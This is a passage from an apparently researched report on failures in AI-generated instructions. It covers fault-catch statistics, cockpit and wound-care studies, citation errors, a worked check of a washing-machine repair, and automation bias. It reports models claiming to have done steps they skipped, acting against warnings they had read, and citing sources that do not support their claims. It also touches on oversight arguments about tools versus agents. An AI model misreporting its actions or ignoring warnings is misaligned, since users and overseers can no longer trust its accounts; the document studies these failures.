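| Person caught it | 17 | 7 | 24 |
| Person missed it | 3 | 13 | 16 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The person catches 24 of the 40 faults (60%) and the AI reviewer catches 20 (50%). If their errors were independent, both would miss about 8 of the same faults, and together they would catch about 32. In fact both miss 13 and together they catch 27, only 3 more than the person catches alone.

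The formula that Nogueira and colleagues used for programs shows whether this overlap could be chance. If one reviewer misses F₁ of T faults and the other misses F₂, the number that both should miss by chance is:

F₁ × F₂ / T = 16 × 20 / 40 = 8

The variance of that number is:

F₁ × F₂ × (T − F₁) × (T − F₂) / (T² × (T − 1)) ≈ 2.5

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 1.6. The 13 shared misses are about three standard deviations above the 8 expected, which is unlikely to be chance. The catch rates are much less certain. With 40 faults, the person's true rate on similar faults could plausibly be from 45% to 74%.

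False alarms also take up reviewers' time. Agarwal and colleagues collected, but didn't test, an article's claim that CodeRabbit catches about 82% of planted bugs with a 15% false positive rate. Suppose that rate means the tool flags 15% of sound changes. Of the shop's earlier 134 proposals, 20 of which were wrong, it would then flag about 16 wrong ones and 17 sound ones, so about half of its alarms would be false.

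The shop should repeat the test when either model changes, using new faults so that nobody can rely on memory. It should also look at what the 13 shared misses have in common. If most of them break a business rule that isn't in the request, a third model is unlikely to help, and the shop should ask the bookkeeper to review those changes instead.

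## What goes wrong when people follow generated instructions

The shop can plant realistic faults because its repository records past faults. Chatbot recipes and repair instructions leave no such record, so most of the evidence on how generated instructions fail comes from experiments, many of them about medical care.

### Seven ways for a procedure to fail

| Failure | Harmless example | Result |
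|---|---|---|
| Missing step | A bread recipe lists yeast but leaves out the step of adding it | The loaf is flat |
| Wrong order | The plan for a bookcase fixes the back panel before the shelves, which slide in from behind | The shelves won't go in |
| Wrong quantity | A soup recipe has a tablespoon of salt instead of a teaspoon | Nobody eats the soup |
| Missing precondition or warning | A cake recipe doesn't mention that the cake must be cold before icing | The icing runs off |
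| Moving on too early | Painting instructions go straight from the first coat to the second, with no check that the first is dry | The roller lifts the first coat |
| No stopping rule | Advice on sanding a veneered table doesn't include when to stop | The sandpaper goes through the veneer |
| Advice for another situation | A gardener follows advice to prune in spring, but this hydrangea flowers on last year's stems | There are no flowers that summer |

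In most of these cases, every sentence of the instructions could be true. Someone could compare the bread recipe with a cookbook line by line and find nothing wrong, because the fault is a line that isn't there. The pruning advice is right for other hydrangeas. (Outdated advice from training data usually belongs in the last row too, since it once suited an earlier product or rule.)

The failures also differ in how soon the person notices them. Someone whose shelves won't go in notices at once and can take the back panel off again. The gardener finds out months later and may blame the weather rather than the instructions.

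### How small errors add up

Suppose a procedure has 20 steps, each step has a 99% chance of being right, and errors in different steps are independent. The chance that the whole procedure is right is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If each step in a 20-step procedure has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, about 18 in every 100 such procedures will contain at least one wrong step. If each step were right 95% of the time, only 36% of the procedures would be fully correct. For 95% of them to be fully correct, each step would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

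The person following the instructions can also make mistakes. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of being written correctly and a 99% chance of being carried out correctly, the chance that all 20 go well is about 67%.

Errors in real instructions probably aren't independent. If a model writes instructions for the wrong kind of boiler, several steps will be wrong together. With 99% accuracy per step, the share of fully correct procedures could be anywhere from 82%, if errors are independent, to 99%, if each procedure is either entirely right or entirely wrong. A wrong step can also be harmless, so the share of procedures containing an error, up to 18%, is not an estimate of how often people come to harm.

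In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) measured how the length of a procedure affects how accurately models follow it. They gave 15 open models lists of simple sums in which each step used earlier results, and asked for the final number. The prompt included every step, so the models only had to carry them out. On average, they got the right answer for 63% of the 5-step procedures and 20% of the 95-step ones. When steps could use results from up to seven steps back, instead of only the most recent, accuracy fell by another 24 percentage points.

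Models made arithmetic errors, and as procedures got longer, they also more often wrote out too few steps or failed to give an answer in the required form.

These results also show how badly the independence formula can predict. An accuracy of 63% over 5 steps would mean about 91% per step, and at that rate fewer than one in 6,000 of the 95-step procedures would have come out right, but one in five did. The average combines strong models with weak ones, and easy additions with divisions and multiplications that produced enormous numbers, so a single per-step rate can't describe it.

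Panda and colleagues did not test any commercial frontier models, and a coding agent could avoid the problem by running the sums as a program. Their experiment is more relevant when a chatbot guides a person through a long job. No program can track which screws the person has already tightened, so the model has to do it from the conversation.

### Emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit

Stronger models have also left out steps in an experiment where they had to act instead of calculate. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on emergencies in two types of light aircraft, such as an engine failure or an electrical fire. The model carried out the procedure itself, with no person following instructions. It read instruments and set switches in a simulated cockpit while an imaginary human pilot flew the aircraft.

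A run succeeded only if the model reached every goal the researchers had taken from the aircraft's handbook and broke no safety rule. Correcting a dangerous setting later didn't cancel the violation. Each model attempted all 73 tasks three times. Success rates ranged from 12.3% for a Qwen3.5 model to 72.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which succeeded in all three attempts on 53.4% of the tasks.

The models had neither the handbook's emergency procedures nor a checklist, so they had to rely on information about flying from their training. A real pilot would have both, and the success rates don't show how well the models would do with the same material.

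Of the 1,604 failed runs, about two thirds achieved the most important results but left something else undone. An engine might be running again, for example, while another control was still in the wrong position. Only 20 runs reached every goal but broke a safety rule. Yuan and colleagues then read all 557 failed runs of four models that show their reasoning, and sorted the failures into six classes:

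| Class of failure | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Missing critical step | Never performed or mentioned a required step in any run of that kind of emergency |
| Reasoned deviation | Gave a plausible reason for an action that conflicted with the handbook |
| Acting against feedback | Read a warning and carried on regardless |
| Execution drift | Planned a step, or claimed to have done it, but didn't do it |
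| Inconsistent execution | Left out a step that it had performed in another run, with no visible reason |
| Misreading the situation | Misjudged an instrument, the affected side or the task |

Inconsistent execution was the most common problem, at 54.4%, followed by reasoned deviation at 39.1%. In one run, a model left the standby battery off while restoring power because switching it off had been part of dealing with the fire. In another, a model treated an active electrical-fire warning as left over from a fire that was already out.

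A model that skips steps unpredictably when it carries out a task may also skip them when it writes instructions for people. In 31% of model-task pairs, the model succeeded in some of its three attempts and failed in others, so a chatbot that gave one person a complete procedure may leave out a step for the next.

Deviations that a model gives reasons for may be harder to eliminate than slips. Some of the models' reasons made sense as general knowledge about aircraft but were wrong for the particular aircraft. The researchers identified 20 tasks from the kinds of emergency where several models had given the same mistaken reason. Across the 12 models, a 10-point rise in overall success was associated with a rise of about 4 points on these tasks and about 12 points on the others. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40% of its attempts on the 20 tasks, but in 80% on another 20 that were equally hard for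 the weakest models. Stronger models seem to make far fewer slips but still apply some general rules where they don't fit.

### A correct procedure and a patient the model can't see

A chatbot that helps someone with a physical job usually has only the information that person gives it, whereas a model that operates a cockpit can at least read the instruments.

In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) studied 73 people having surgery for skin cancer. While waiting for a surgeon to close their wounds, the patients practised a 14-step dressing routine on a mock wound, guided by a voice assistant. A medically trained researcher operated the assistant behind the scenes, choosing recorded instructions and answering unexpected questions.

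The patients asked 171 questions, of which 160 needed an answer. Answering 67 of the 160 (41.9%) required knowing the procedure and also what the patient was holding or had already done. For example, a patient might hold something up and ask whether it was the tape, or cut a dressing and ask whether the size was right.

The researchers then gave the same questions and conversations, as text, to seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They sorted errors into five categories, and these are examples of each from the models they tested:

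| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice | A patient didn't know which side of the dressing should face the wound. The model chose the shiny side, although either was fine. |
| Unseen things treated as known | A patient asked whether a packet was the Vaseline. The model confirmed it without being able to see the packet. |
| Moving on too early | A patient asked only whether to throw away the old gauze. The model agreed and added that the patient should go on to wash the wound. |
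| Question not answered | A patient couldn't tell which item was the non-stick dressing. The model told them to take it out of the bag. |
| Known information ignored | A patient had just cleaned the counter and asked how the assistant knew it was clean. The model told them to clean it. |

The models made at least one error in 68% of their answers on average when they had only the conversation. Adding the full 14-step procedure reduced this to 63%, and adding a four-page aftercare handout reduced it to 55%. The best model still had errors in 39% of its answers.

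Adding the full procedure also introduced a new problem, which was that models mentioned later steps too soon. With the procedure, 35 answers began doing this and only 7 stopped. This happened with all seven models except Claude 3.5 Haiku. For example, a patient at the hand-washing step asked, "Do I do it?" Without the procedure, GPT-4o confirmed that the patient should wash their hands. With it, GPT-4o also mentioned the next step, putting the bag of supplies on the counter. The procedure listed the next step, but it couldn't show whether the patient had finished washing.

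The 35 answers are only about 3% of the 1,197 pairs that the researchers could compare, and overall the models did better with the procedure than without it. These patients, whose average age was about 73, were listening to a voice and had to remember anything it mentioned too soon, although a person who wants to plan ahead may like to hear the next step.

The overall error rates are less certain than they look because GPT-4o marked the answers, and it agreed with the human judges about 84% of the time on whether an answer contained an error. Many of the errors would be harmless, such as requiring one particular side of the dressing.

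Telling the models to avoid these mistakes helped, but errors remained common. In a second round, Bali and colleagues instructed six models not to guess at things they couldn't see and not to move on before the patient had finished. The six included three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The average error rate was 47.5%, and the best combination of model and background information had errors in 28.1% of its answers.

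Useful answers were possible without a camera. The researchers wrote reference answers using the same text as the models, and when a patient asked about an object the assistant couldn't see, they often described what to look for. For the Vaseline, they said it was in a labelled packet. A camera might settle many such questions, but the study didn't test one, and a real wound at home would raise other questions, for instance about pain or bleeding.

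Even with the handout, wrong advice was the largest category for six of the seven models. Better medical information is worth having, but a model given the full, correct procedure can still give the wrong instruction for a particular patient at a particular moment.

### Good answers and poor decisions

People can also get poor results from a model that performs well on its own. In a randomised study led from Oxford, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios and asked them what was wrong and what to do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that the models alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of the scenarios, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

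*Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) adds in a later revision that people with models were no better than a control group at choosing what to do and were worse at naming the condition. Bean and colleagues traced the problem to people giving the models incomplete information and having trouble using the suggestions they received. The owner of the marble worktop also gave incomplete information, with no way of knowing that the worktop mattered.

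The decisions in that study were hypothetical, and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) all date from 2024. A newer model may respond with better questions before giving an answer. Even so, the size of the gap is a good reason not to use a model's exam score to predict how well its users will do.

The closest independent comparison is a German trial reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 600 people without medical training each read a description of a real patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care at home. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app, and chose again.

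| Advice from | Right choice before | Right choice after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Ada | 53.2% | 64.5% |

The researchers entered the full description into ChatGPT themselves and showed participants the finished answer. Unlike participants in Bean and colleagues' study, who talked to a model live, these participants couldn't leave anything out. ChatGPT's advice still didn't improve their choices.

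This may be partly because the advice wasn't much better than their own judgement. The systematic review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* found that language models were 58% to 76% accurate on this kind of decision, and laypeople 47% to 62%. The improvement with Ada shows that people can benefit from automated advice, at least when the tool is good. In interviews for the same study, some people complained of generic answers or felt overwhelmed by the amount of information.

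Everyday wording alone probably doesn't explain the poor results. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated a different study of medical urgency, using 17 invented cases. Five models averaged 70.1% on messages written as a patient might write them and 63.6% on exam-style versions. Real patients may leave out more than these messages did.

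People also can't always tell when advice is wrong. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from a chatbot, participants mostly agreed with the accurate answers, but their reactions to the inaccurate ones ranged from strong scepticism to considerable agreement, depending on the scenario. Medical training may not solve this either. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* cites a trial in which access to a model didn't significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 doctors, although the model did well alone.

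In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices did hands-on laboratory work. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% finished the core task, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. If the two groups were about the same size, that is roughly four people against five, so the trial can't show whether the models helped slightly or did slight harm. Access to models from mid-2025 was clearly not enough for most of these novices to finish the task, though newer models may do better.

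### A documented injury

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online, and used it for three months. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and he later had hallucinations. The doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning, and he recovered with treatment.

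The man's poisoning is well established, but the model's part in it is uncertain because his doctors never saw the conversation. They couldn't know what he had asked or whether the reply included a warning. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its suggestions included bromide. The reply mentioned that context mattered, but it contained no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. The doctors thought the advice he had read probably concerned some other purpose, such as cleaning. If so, a correct statement about cleaning became dangerous when he applied it to food.

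One published case doesn't show how often people are harmed by following a chatbot's instructions. A doctor who doesn't ask where a patient got an idea won't hear about the chatbot, and someone with a minor injury may never see a doctor.

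## Checking instructions before anyone follows them

People can check household instructions before following them, even though a test suite can't run them. The easiest checks should come first, because they show which steps need more demanding ones.

Suppose Rosa's washing machine fills very slowly. A chatbot suggests that the small filter where the water hose joins the machine is clogged, and gives her these steps:

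1. Switch the machine off and unplug it.
2. Pull the machine forward until you can reach the back.
3. Hold a bowl under the water hose and unscrew the hose from the machine.
4. Pull out the filter with flat-nosed pliers and rinse it.
5. Push the filter back in.
6. Screw the hose back on by hand, then tighten it two full turns with the pliers.
7. Open the water tap and look for drips.
8. Push the machine back, plug it in and start a short wash.

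The diagnosis is right, but the instructions contain a wrong quantity and leave out a step.

### Sort the steps by what a mistake would cost

For each step, Rosa asks whether she could undo it and what harm a mistake could do. A mistake in step 3 could flood the floor, and one in step 6 could crack the plastic inlet, which would mean buying a new part. Step 1 is easy, but skipping it would mean handling water beside a live machine. She can redo most of the other steps. Sorting them this way takes about a minute and leaves her steps 1, 3 and 6 to check closely.

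Laboratories make a similar distinction. Under the protocol in *Mass Spectrometry-Based Omics*, a guide to measuring large numbers of molecules in a sample, staff can correct a wrong software setting by reprocessing the stored data. If a sample is contaminated, reprocessing won't help, and they have to prepare or measure it again.

Sorting the steps won't reveal a missing step. It also depends on knowing what could go wrong, and the owner of the marble worktop would have counted vinegar as safe. A step that involves an unfamiliar material or part should be treated as potentially damaging until someone has checked it.

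### Trace quantities, limits and warnings to a source

Numbers and limits deserve attention early because a small slip can change the result completely. Clinicians who correct AI-drafted notes often change details such as names and medication doses, according to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*

The critical number in Rosa's instructions is "two full turns". She finds the manual for her exact model, where the installation page allows hand-tightening plus at most a quarter turn. The chatbot's figure is eight times that limit. Rosa finds this error in five minutes, but she can't use the manual to find the other one because it doesn't cover cleaning the filter.

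Rosa could also ask the chatbot for its source, but she would have to open whatever it cited. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by the tested models and research agents were invented.

More often, the cited page exists and is on topic but doesn't support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with citations. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A language model judged the claims and counted uncertain cases as unsupported, so the true support rates may be somewhat higher.

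Letting models make more tool calls, such as searches, made their citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit from 2 calls to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Readers therefore still need to open the references, even when the list is long.

Other studies give a similar range. *DeepTRACE* reports citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across search engines and research agents. The results aren't directly comparable, because the measured rate depends on who or what checks the citations, as *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) points out.

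A model can cite a page for a statement that didn't come from that page. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model added a citation was separable from whether the cited passage had produced the statement.

A model that searches the web may answer without opening a page. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked models about facts that had changed after their training. GPT-5.6 Luna, using its ordinary web search, opened no page in 53.6% of the cases where it searched. In one case, it confirmed that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, five months after his successor had taken over, and cited an old article on PayPal's own site.

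In one part of that study, Walters and colleagues asked seven model configurations for a source. The cited page contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers but only 6 of 694 up-to-date ones, so opening it would have exposed most of the outdated answers. In the PayPal case, though, the page was as old as the answer, so a reader also has to check the page's date.

Asking a model for word-for-word quotations makes its claims faster to check but doesn't replace checking. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 clinical questions from official guidelines and support every claim with a quotation. Claude Opus 5 gave a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%.

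Most of the gap came from details that weren't in the quotations. For example, one answer recommended low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the quotation gave only the dose and the purpose. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search the sections that Opus 5 had read, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. The missing detail is often close to the quotation, so the surrounding text is worth reading. It also helps to check whether the answer has changed "should" to "must" or applied advice for one group to everybody.

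Instructions still need checking when a model bases them on an official text. In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, GPT-4 made clinical guidelines slightly easier to read but changed the meaning of a minority of the information, mostly by leaving things out.

Instructions can also match their source and still be wrong for the case. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three doctors reviewed a model's recommendations for 20 patients who might need help with breathing. The recommendations matched the guidelines in 95% of cases, but the doctors agreed with only 65% of them. Important information was missing in six cases.

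Occasionally the source itself is wrong. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes how two models audited 28 published cancer guidelines and flagged an error in a leukaemia scoring formula that could make a high-risk patient look low-risk. When a step can't be undone, checking a second source is worth the few extra minutes, as long as that source didn't copy the first.

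### Ask three questions about each step

The next check needs no source. For every step that she marked as costly, Rosa asks:

1. What must already be true?
2. What should I see if it worked?
3. When should I stop?

The tap must be closed before the hose comes off in step 3, so that there is no water pressure behind the hose, but no step closes the tap. Step 7 is a clue, because it opens a tap that would already be open. Rosa has found the second error, and she adds a step to close the tap.

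If the tap is closed, a little water should run into the bowl and then stop. If it keeps running, she should screw the hose back on. Good instructions already include this kind of information. In the study by Bali and colleagues, a patient asked whether a dressing was the right size. The experts recommended replying that it should completely cover the wound, which the patient could check.

It helps to decide what counts as success before starting, because someone tired from a repair may be tempted to call a slow drip "dry". Under the laboratory protocol in *Mass Spectrometry-Based Omics*, staff set the criteria before they interpret the data. For every step, the protocol lists what must be available beforehand, the action, the expected result, what to do if the result is wrong, and what to record.

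A warning may have no effect without a rule for how to respond to it. In one simulated electrical fire, a model tested by Yuan and colleagues left a standby battery connected, so the fire never went out. The model checked the warning display five times and saw the fire warning each time, but still opened the cabin vents and switched the power back on.

Instructions can include pauses that give people a chance to stop. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), GPT-4o wrote guidance for starting power generation on a research testbed. It recommended moving in increments of 5%, waiting 30 seconds after each one, and holding at 80% of the control-rod position before going further. This was a single test scenario, so it illustrates such guidance but can't show how often it would be right.

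### How industry finds the failures in advance

One of industry's best-established methods for asking these questions more systematically is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the British chemical company ICI developed in the 1960s. A small team that knows the equipment takes one step at a time and writes down what the step should achieve. The team then goes through a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "early", and asks how the step could depart from that intention. For each realistic departure, the team records the cause, the consequence, any existing safeguard and any further action needed.

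Here is a short version for Rosa's repair:

| Guide word | What could happen | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | She doesn't close the tap | Water sprays over the floor | Add a step that closes it |
| Less | She closes the tap only partly | Water keeps running into the bowl | Loosen the hose slightly and wait |
| More | She overtightens the hose | The plastic inlet cracks | Limit tightening to a quarter turn |
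| Early | She pushes the machine back before checking for drips | A leak goes unnoticed | Put dry paper under the joint and wait |
| Other than | She removes the waste hose by mistake | Dirty water runs out | Trace the hose back to the tap first |

"No" is particularly useful for generated instructions because it makes people ask about actions the instructions may have left out. Rosa can go through her costly steps in about ten minutes, whereas a HAZOP of a factory can take a team weeks. The method finds only departures that somebody can imagine, and it usually considers them one at a time, so it may miss two small mistakes that are harmful only together.

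### Rehearse before doing it for real

After closing the tap, Rosa can take a minute to test it by holding the bowl under the hose and loosening the hose a quarter turn. If she has closed the wrong tap, she will find out while the hose is still attached. In a dry run, she would go through the motions without undoing anything, to check whether she can reach the tap and whether the pliers fit behind the machine.

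A trial has to resemble the real job. A ten-minute test won't reveal a joint that starts to leak after a week.

For procedures that many people will follow, or that are dangerous to try, it can be worth turning the rules into a program. Yuan and colleagues did this with the emergency sections of two aircraft handbooks. Their program contains the goals for each emergency, rules for what each action changes, and 259 safety constraints. These constraints cover settings that are always forbidden, settings forbidden in certain conditions, and things that must happen within the first few actions. For instance, the model must not open the vents while a fire is burning.

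The researchers also tested the program. A solver that did nothing had to score zero, and a reference solution had to reach every goal without breaking a rule. They then manually compared the rules with the handbooks.

For Rosa's repair, a rule that the hose may come off only if the tap is closed would catch the missing step. A program that applies this rule and starts with the tap open would reject step 3. But it would accept two full turns in step 6 unless somebody had entered the limit from the manual, so converting instructions into a program doesn't replace tracing them to their sources. It's also far too much work for a single household job.

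### What asking the model again can show

Rosa could start three new conversations and ask for the instructions again in each. If two of the answers begin by closing the tap, she has found the omission in a couple of minutes.

Yuan and colleagues' experiment suggests that this often works for forgotten steps. They recorded 25 omitted steps in GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs, and in 88% of those cases the model performed the step in at least one of its other two attempts at the same task. Across the 12 models, the figure ranged from 44% to 89%.

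A mistake that the model makes every time won't show up this way. In the same experiment, between 56% and 88% of the models' failures to reach a goal or obey a safety rule happened again in another attempt. Several models also made some of the same mistakes. For example, a Cessna's handbook requires the crew to switch off one group of electronic instruments immediately when the voltage is too high. All four models whose reasoning the researchers studied left that group on in some attempts, because a pilot needs instruments for navigation and communication. A second model could easily have given the same wrong answer for the same sensible reason.

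Disagreement between answers is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that they are correct. Two full turns can still crack the inlet even if all three of Rosa's new answers recommend them.

### Ask someone who knows the job

A second person checking instructions is most useful if they have done the job before. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* describes an assistant for a Cessna maintenance manual, which was evaluated in 2026 using AI-generated questions and answers. The researchers had people with relevant skills review these questions and answers: two specialists in aircraft maintenance research and two certified technicians with experience of that aircraft.

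Rosa should ask a neighbour how they would do the repair before showing them the chatbot's version. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that reviewers of a finished text may find omissions particularly hard to spot. The neighbour might mention something that isn't in the manual and that Rosa didn't ask about, for example that old taps can seize and that she should find the main valve first.

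In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, experts found errors in 16% of 1,420 generated paragraphs that explained cancer specialists' findings to patients. Critical errors appeared in 20% of the documents with one way of prompting the model and in 40% with another.

Missing advice can be more common than false statements. In *A locally deployed large language model for pathology-informed and nurse-reviewed communication support*, nurses reviewed 188 texts for bladder-cancer patients. Of these, 20.7% gave too little advice on when to seek further help and 13.8% lacked warnings about serious symptoms, while 5.9% explained the laboratory findings incorrectly.

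The number of errors that remain after review varies widely. *For the record* cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of six doctors removed the invented treatment, and the one who didn't was the least experienced.

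A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues is much less encouraging. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

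The catch rate makes a large difference to a long procedure, such as the earlier 20-step one with an 82% chance of being entirely right. Suppose a check catches four in five wrong steps and someone corrects them. The chance that a step is still wrong falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance that all 20 are right becomes:

0.998²⁰ ≈ 0.96

If the check catches only 30% of the wrong steps, about the rate doctors achieved in Biro and colleagues' study, the chance that all 20 steps are right is 0.993²⁰, or about 87%. Those doctors knew their subject, so expertise alone doesn't guarantee a high catch rate. A reviewer with the manual open and specific questions to answer will probably catch more than one who only reads the instructions through, although none of these studies tested that directly.

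### The corrected repair

After switching off and unplugging the machine and pulling it forward, Rosa now has these steps:

| Step | What must be true first | What she should see | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the tap | She knows where the main valve is | The handle turns until it is fully closed | The tap won't move |
| Loosen the hose a quarter turn over a bowl | The tap is closed | A little water, then none | Water keeps running |
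| Remove the hose, then take out and rinse the filter | The water has stopped | Grit in the filter | The filter is clean, so the diagnosis was probably wrong |
| Refit the filter and hose, with at most a quarter turn after hand-tightening | The rubber seal is in place | The hose screws on straight | It is stiff from the first turn |
| Open the tap slowly | There is dry paper under the joint | The paper is still dry after ten minutes | Any drip |
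| Push the machine back, plug it in and start a short wash | The joint and the plug are dry | The machine fills faster | It still fills slowly |

Checking the instructions took Rosa about half an hour, possibly longer than the repair will take. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may similarly spend more time editing AI-drafted replies than they would have spent writing their own. If the manufacturer had published instructions for cleaning this filter, following them would have been quicker than checking the chatbot's.

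## Keeping people in control when models write the procedures

An old argument about AI safety holds that a system that only gives advice can do little harm, because a person has to act on the advice and can decide not to. For example, the chatbot's mistakes could not damage Rosa's washing machine until she picked up the pliers and acted on its advice.

### Is advice safe because a person acts on it?

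In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished between agents and tools. An agent chooses an action and carries it out, while a tool works out the options and shows them to a person. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it suggests a route, and the driver can ask for another one or ignore it. Karnofsky thought that far more capable systems could work the same way. When asked how to reach a goal, such a system would describe the best action it had found, the likely effects and the alternatives, and then wait for a person to decide.

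The argument is most convincing when people have time and other sources of advice. A bad plan then has no effect until someone carries it out, and before that they can show it to an expert, compare it with another system's plan or ask for a simpler one. They don't even have to assume that the system shares their goals.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses a similar proposal for "oracles", which only answer questions. One advantage is that people could ask several oracles the same question and compare the answers. But Bostrom warns that a powerful search for a plan may find one that meets the stated goal in a way nobody wanted. A person who doesn't notice this will carry out the plan.

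The argument works only if the person can judge the plan. A driver in a strange city will follow directions over a closed bridge that a local driver would reject. In the formula e × (1 − c), where e is the error rate and c is the share of errors that a check catches, c is zero if the person follows wrong plans as readily as right ones.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control systems, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines may act so fast that people understand what they are doing only after it is too late to stop them. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that large organisations already relied on programs that nobody understood. Many programmers had built them over several years and then moved on, leaving staff who could add to the programs but not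 explain them.

The online shop could get into the same position within months if an agent writes its delivery and refund rules and nobody reads them. Staff would still approve every change, but their approval would provide very little oversight.

### Automation bias

In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave tested how readily people accept a chatbot's answer. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered questions from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, where the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The researchers secretly controlled whether the chatbot gave the right answer or a confident wrong one.

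When people consulted the chatbot, their accuracy was 25 percentage points above the baseline if it was right and 15 points below if it was wrong (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that participants accepted wrong answers 80% of the time.

The same figures show why people rely on chatbots. If a chatbot is right with probability q, and its effect on accuracy stays the same, the average effect in percentage points is:

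25 × q − 15 × (1 − q)

This is positive whenever q is above 37.5%. Someone who consults a mediocre chatbot can therefore do better on average but still fail to catch the one mistake that matters.

Incentives helped only partly. In the third experiment, with 450 participants, half received a 20-cent bonus and were told at once whether each answer was right. PsyPost reports that the share of wrong advice people rejected rose from 20% to 42%. Code reviewers rarely get feedback that quickly, and the colleague who approved the shop's first delivery rule had to wait three weeks for it.

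Errors in a model's advice can mislead professionals too. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about 28 points.

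That comparison probably exaggerates how far the errors misled the doctors. The other group received unaltered recommendations for all six cases, so a doctor who ignored the faulty recommendations could still have scored lower for lack of good advice. Shaw and Nave's baseline avoids this problem because it measures how people did without the chatbot.

Experience gives some protection against being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from about 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

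Some studies find much smaller effects, although their measures differ. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the rate when the advice was wrong must be higher. The experts also corrected 29 of their own mistakes by following the AI. A trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. The trial didn't plant errors, so it can't show how those doctors would have responded to bad advice.

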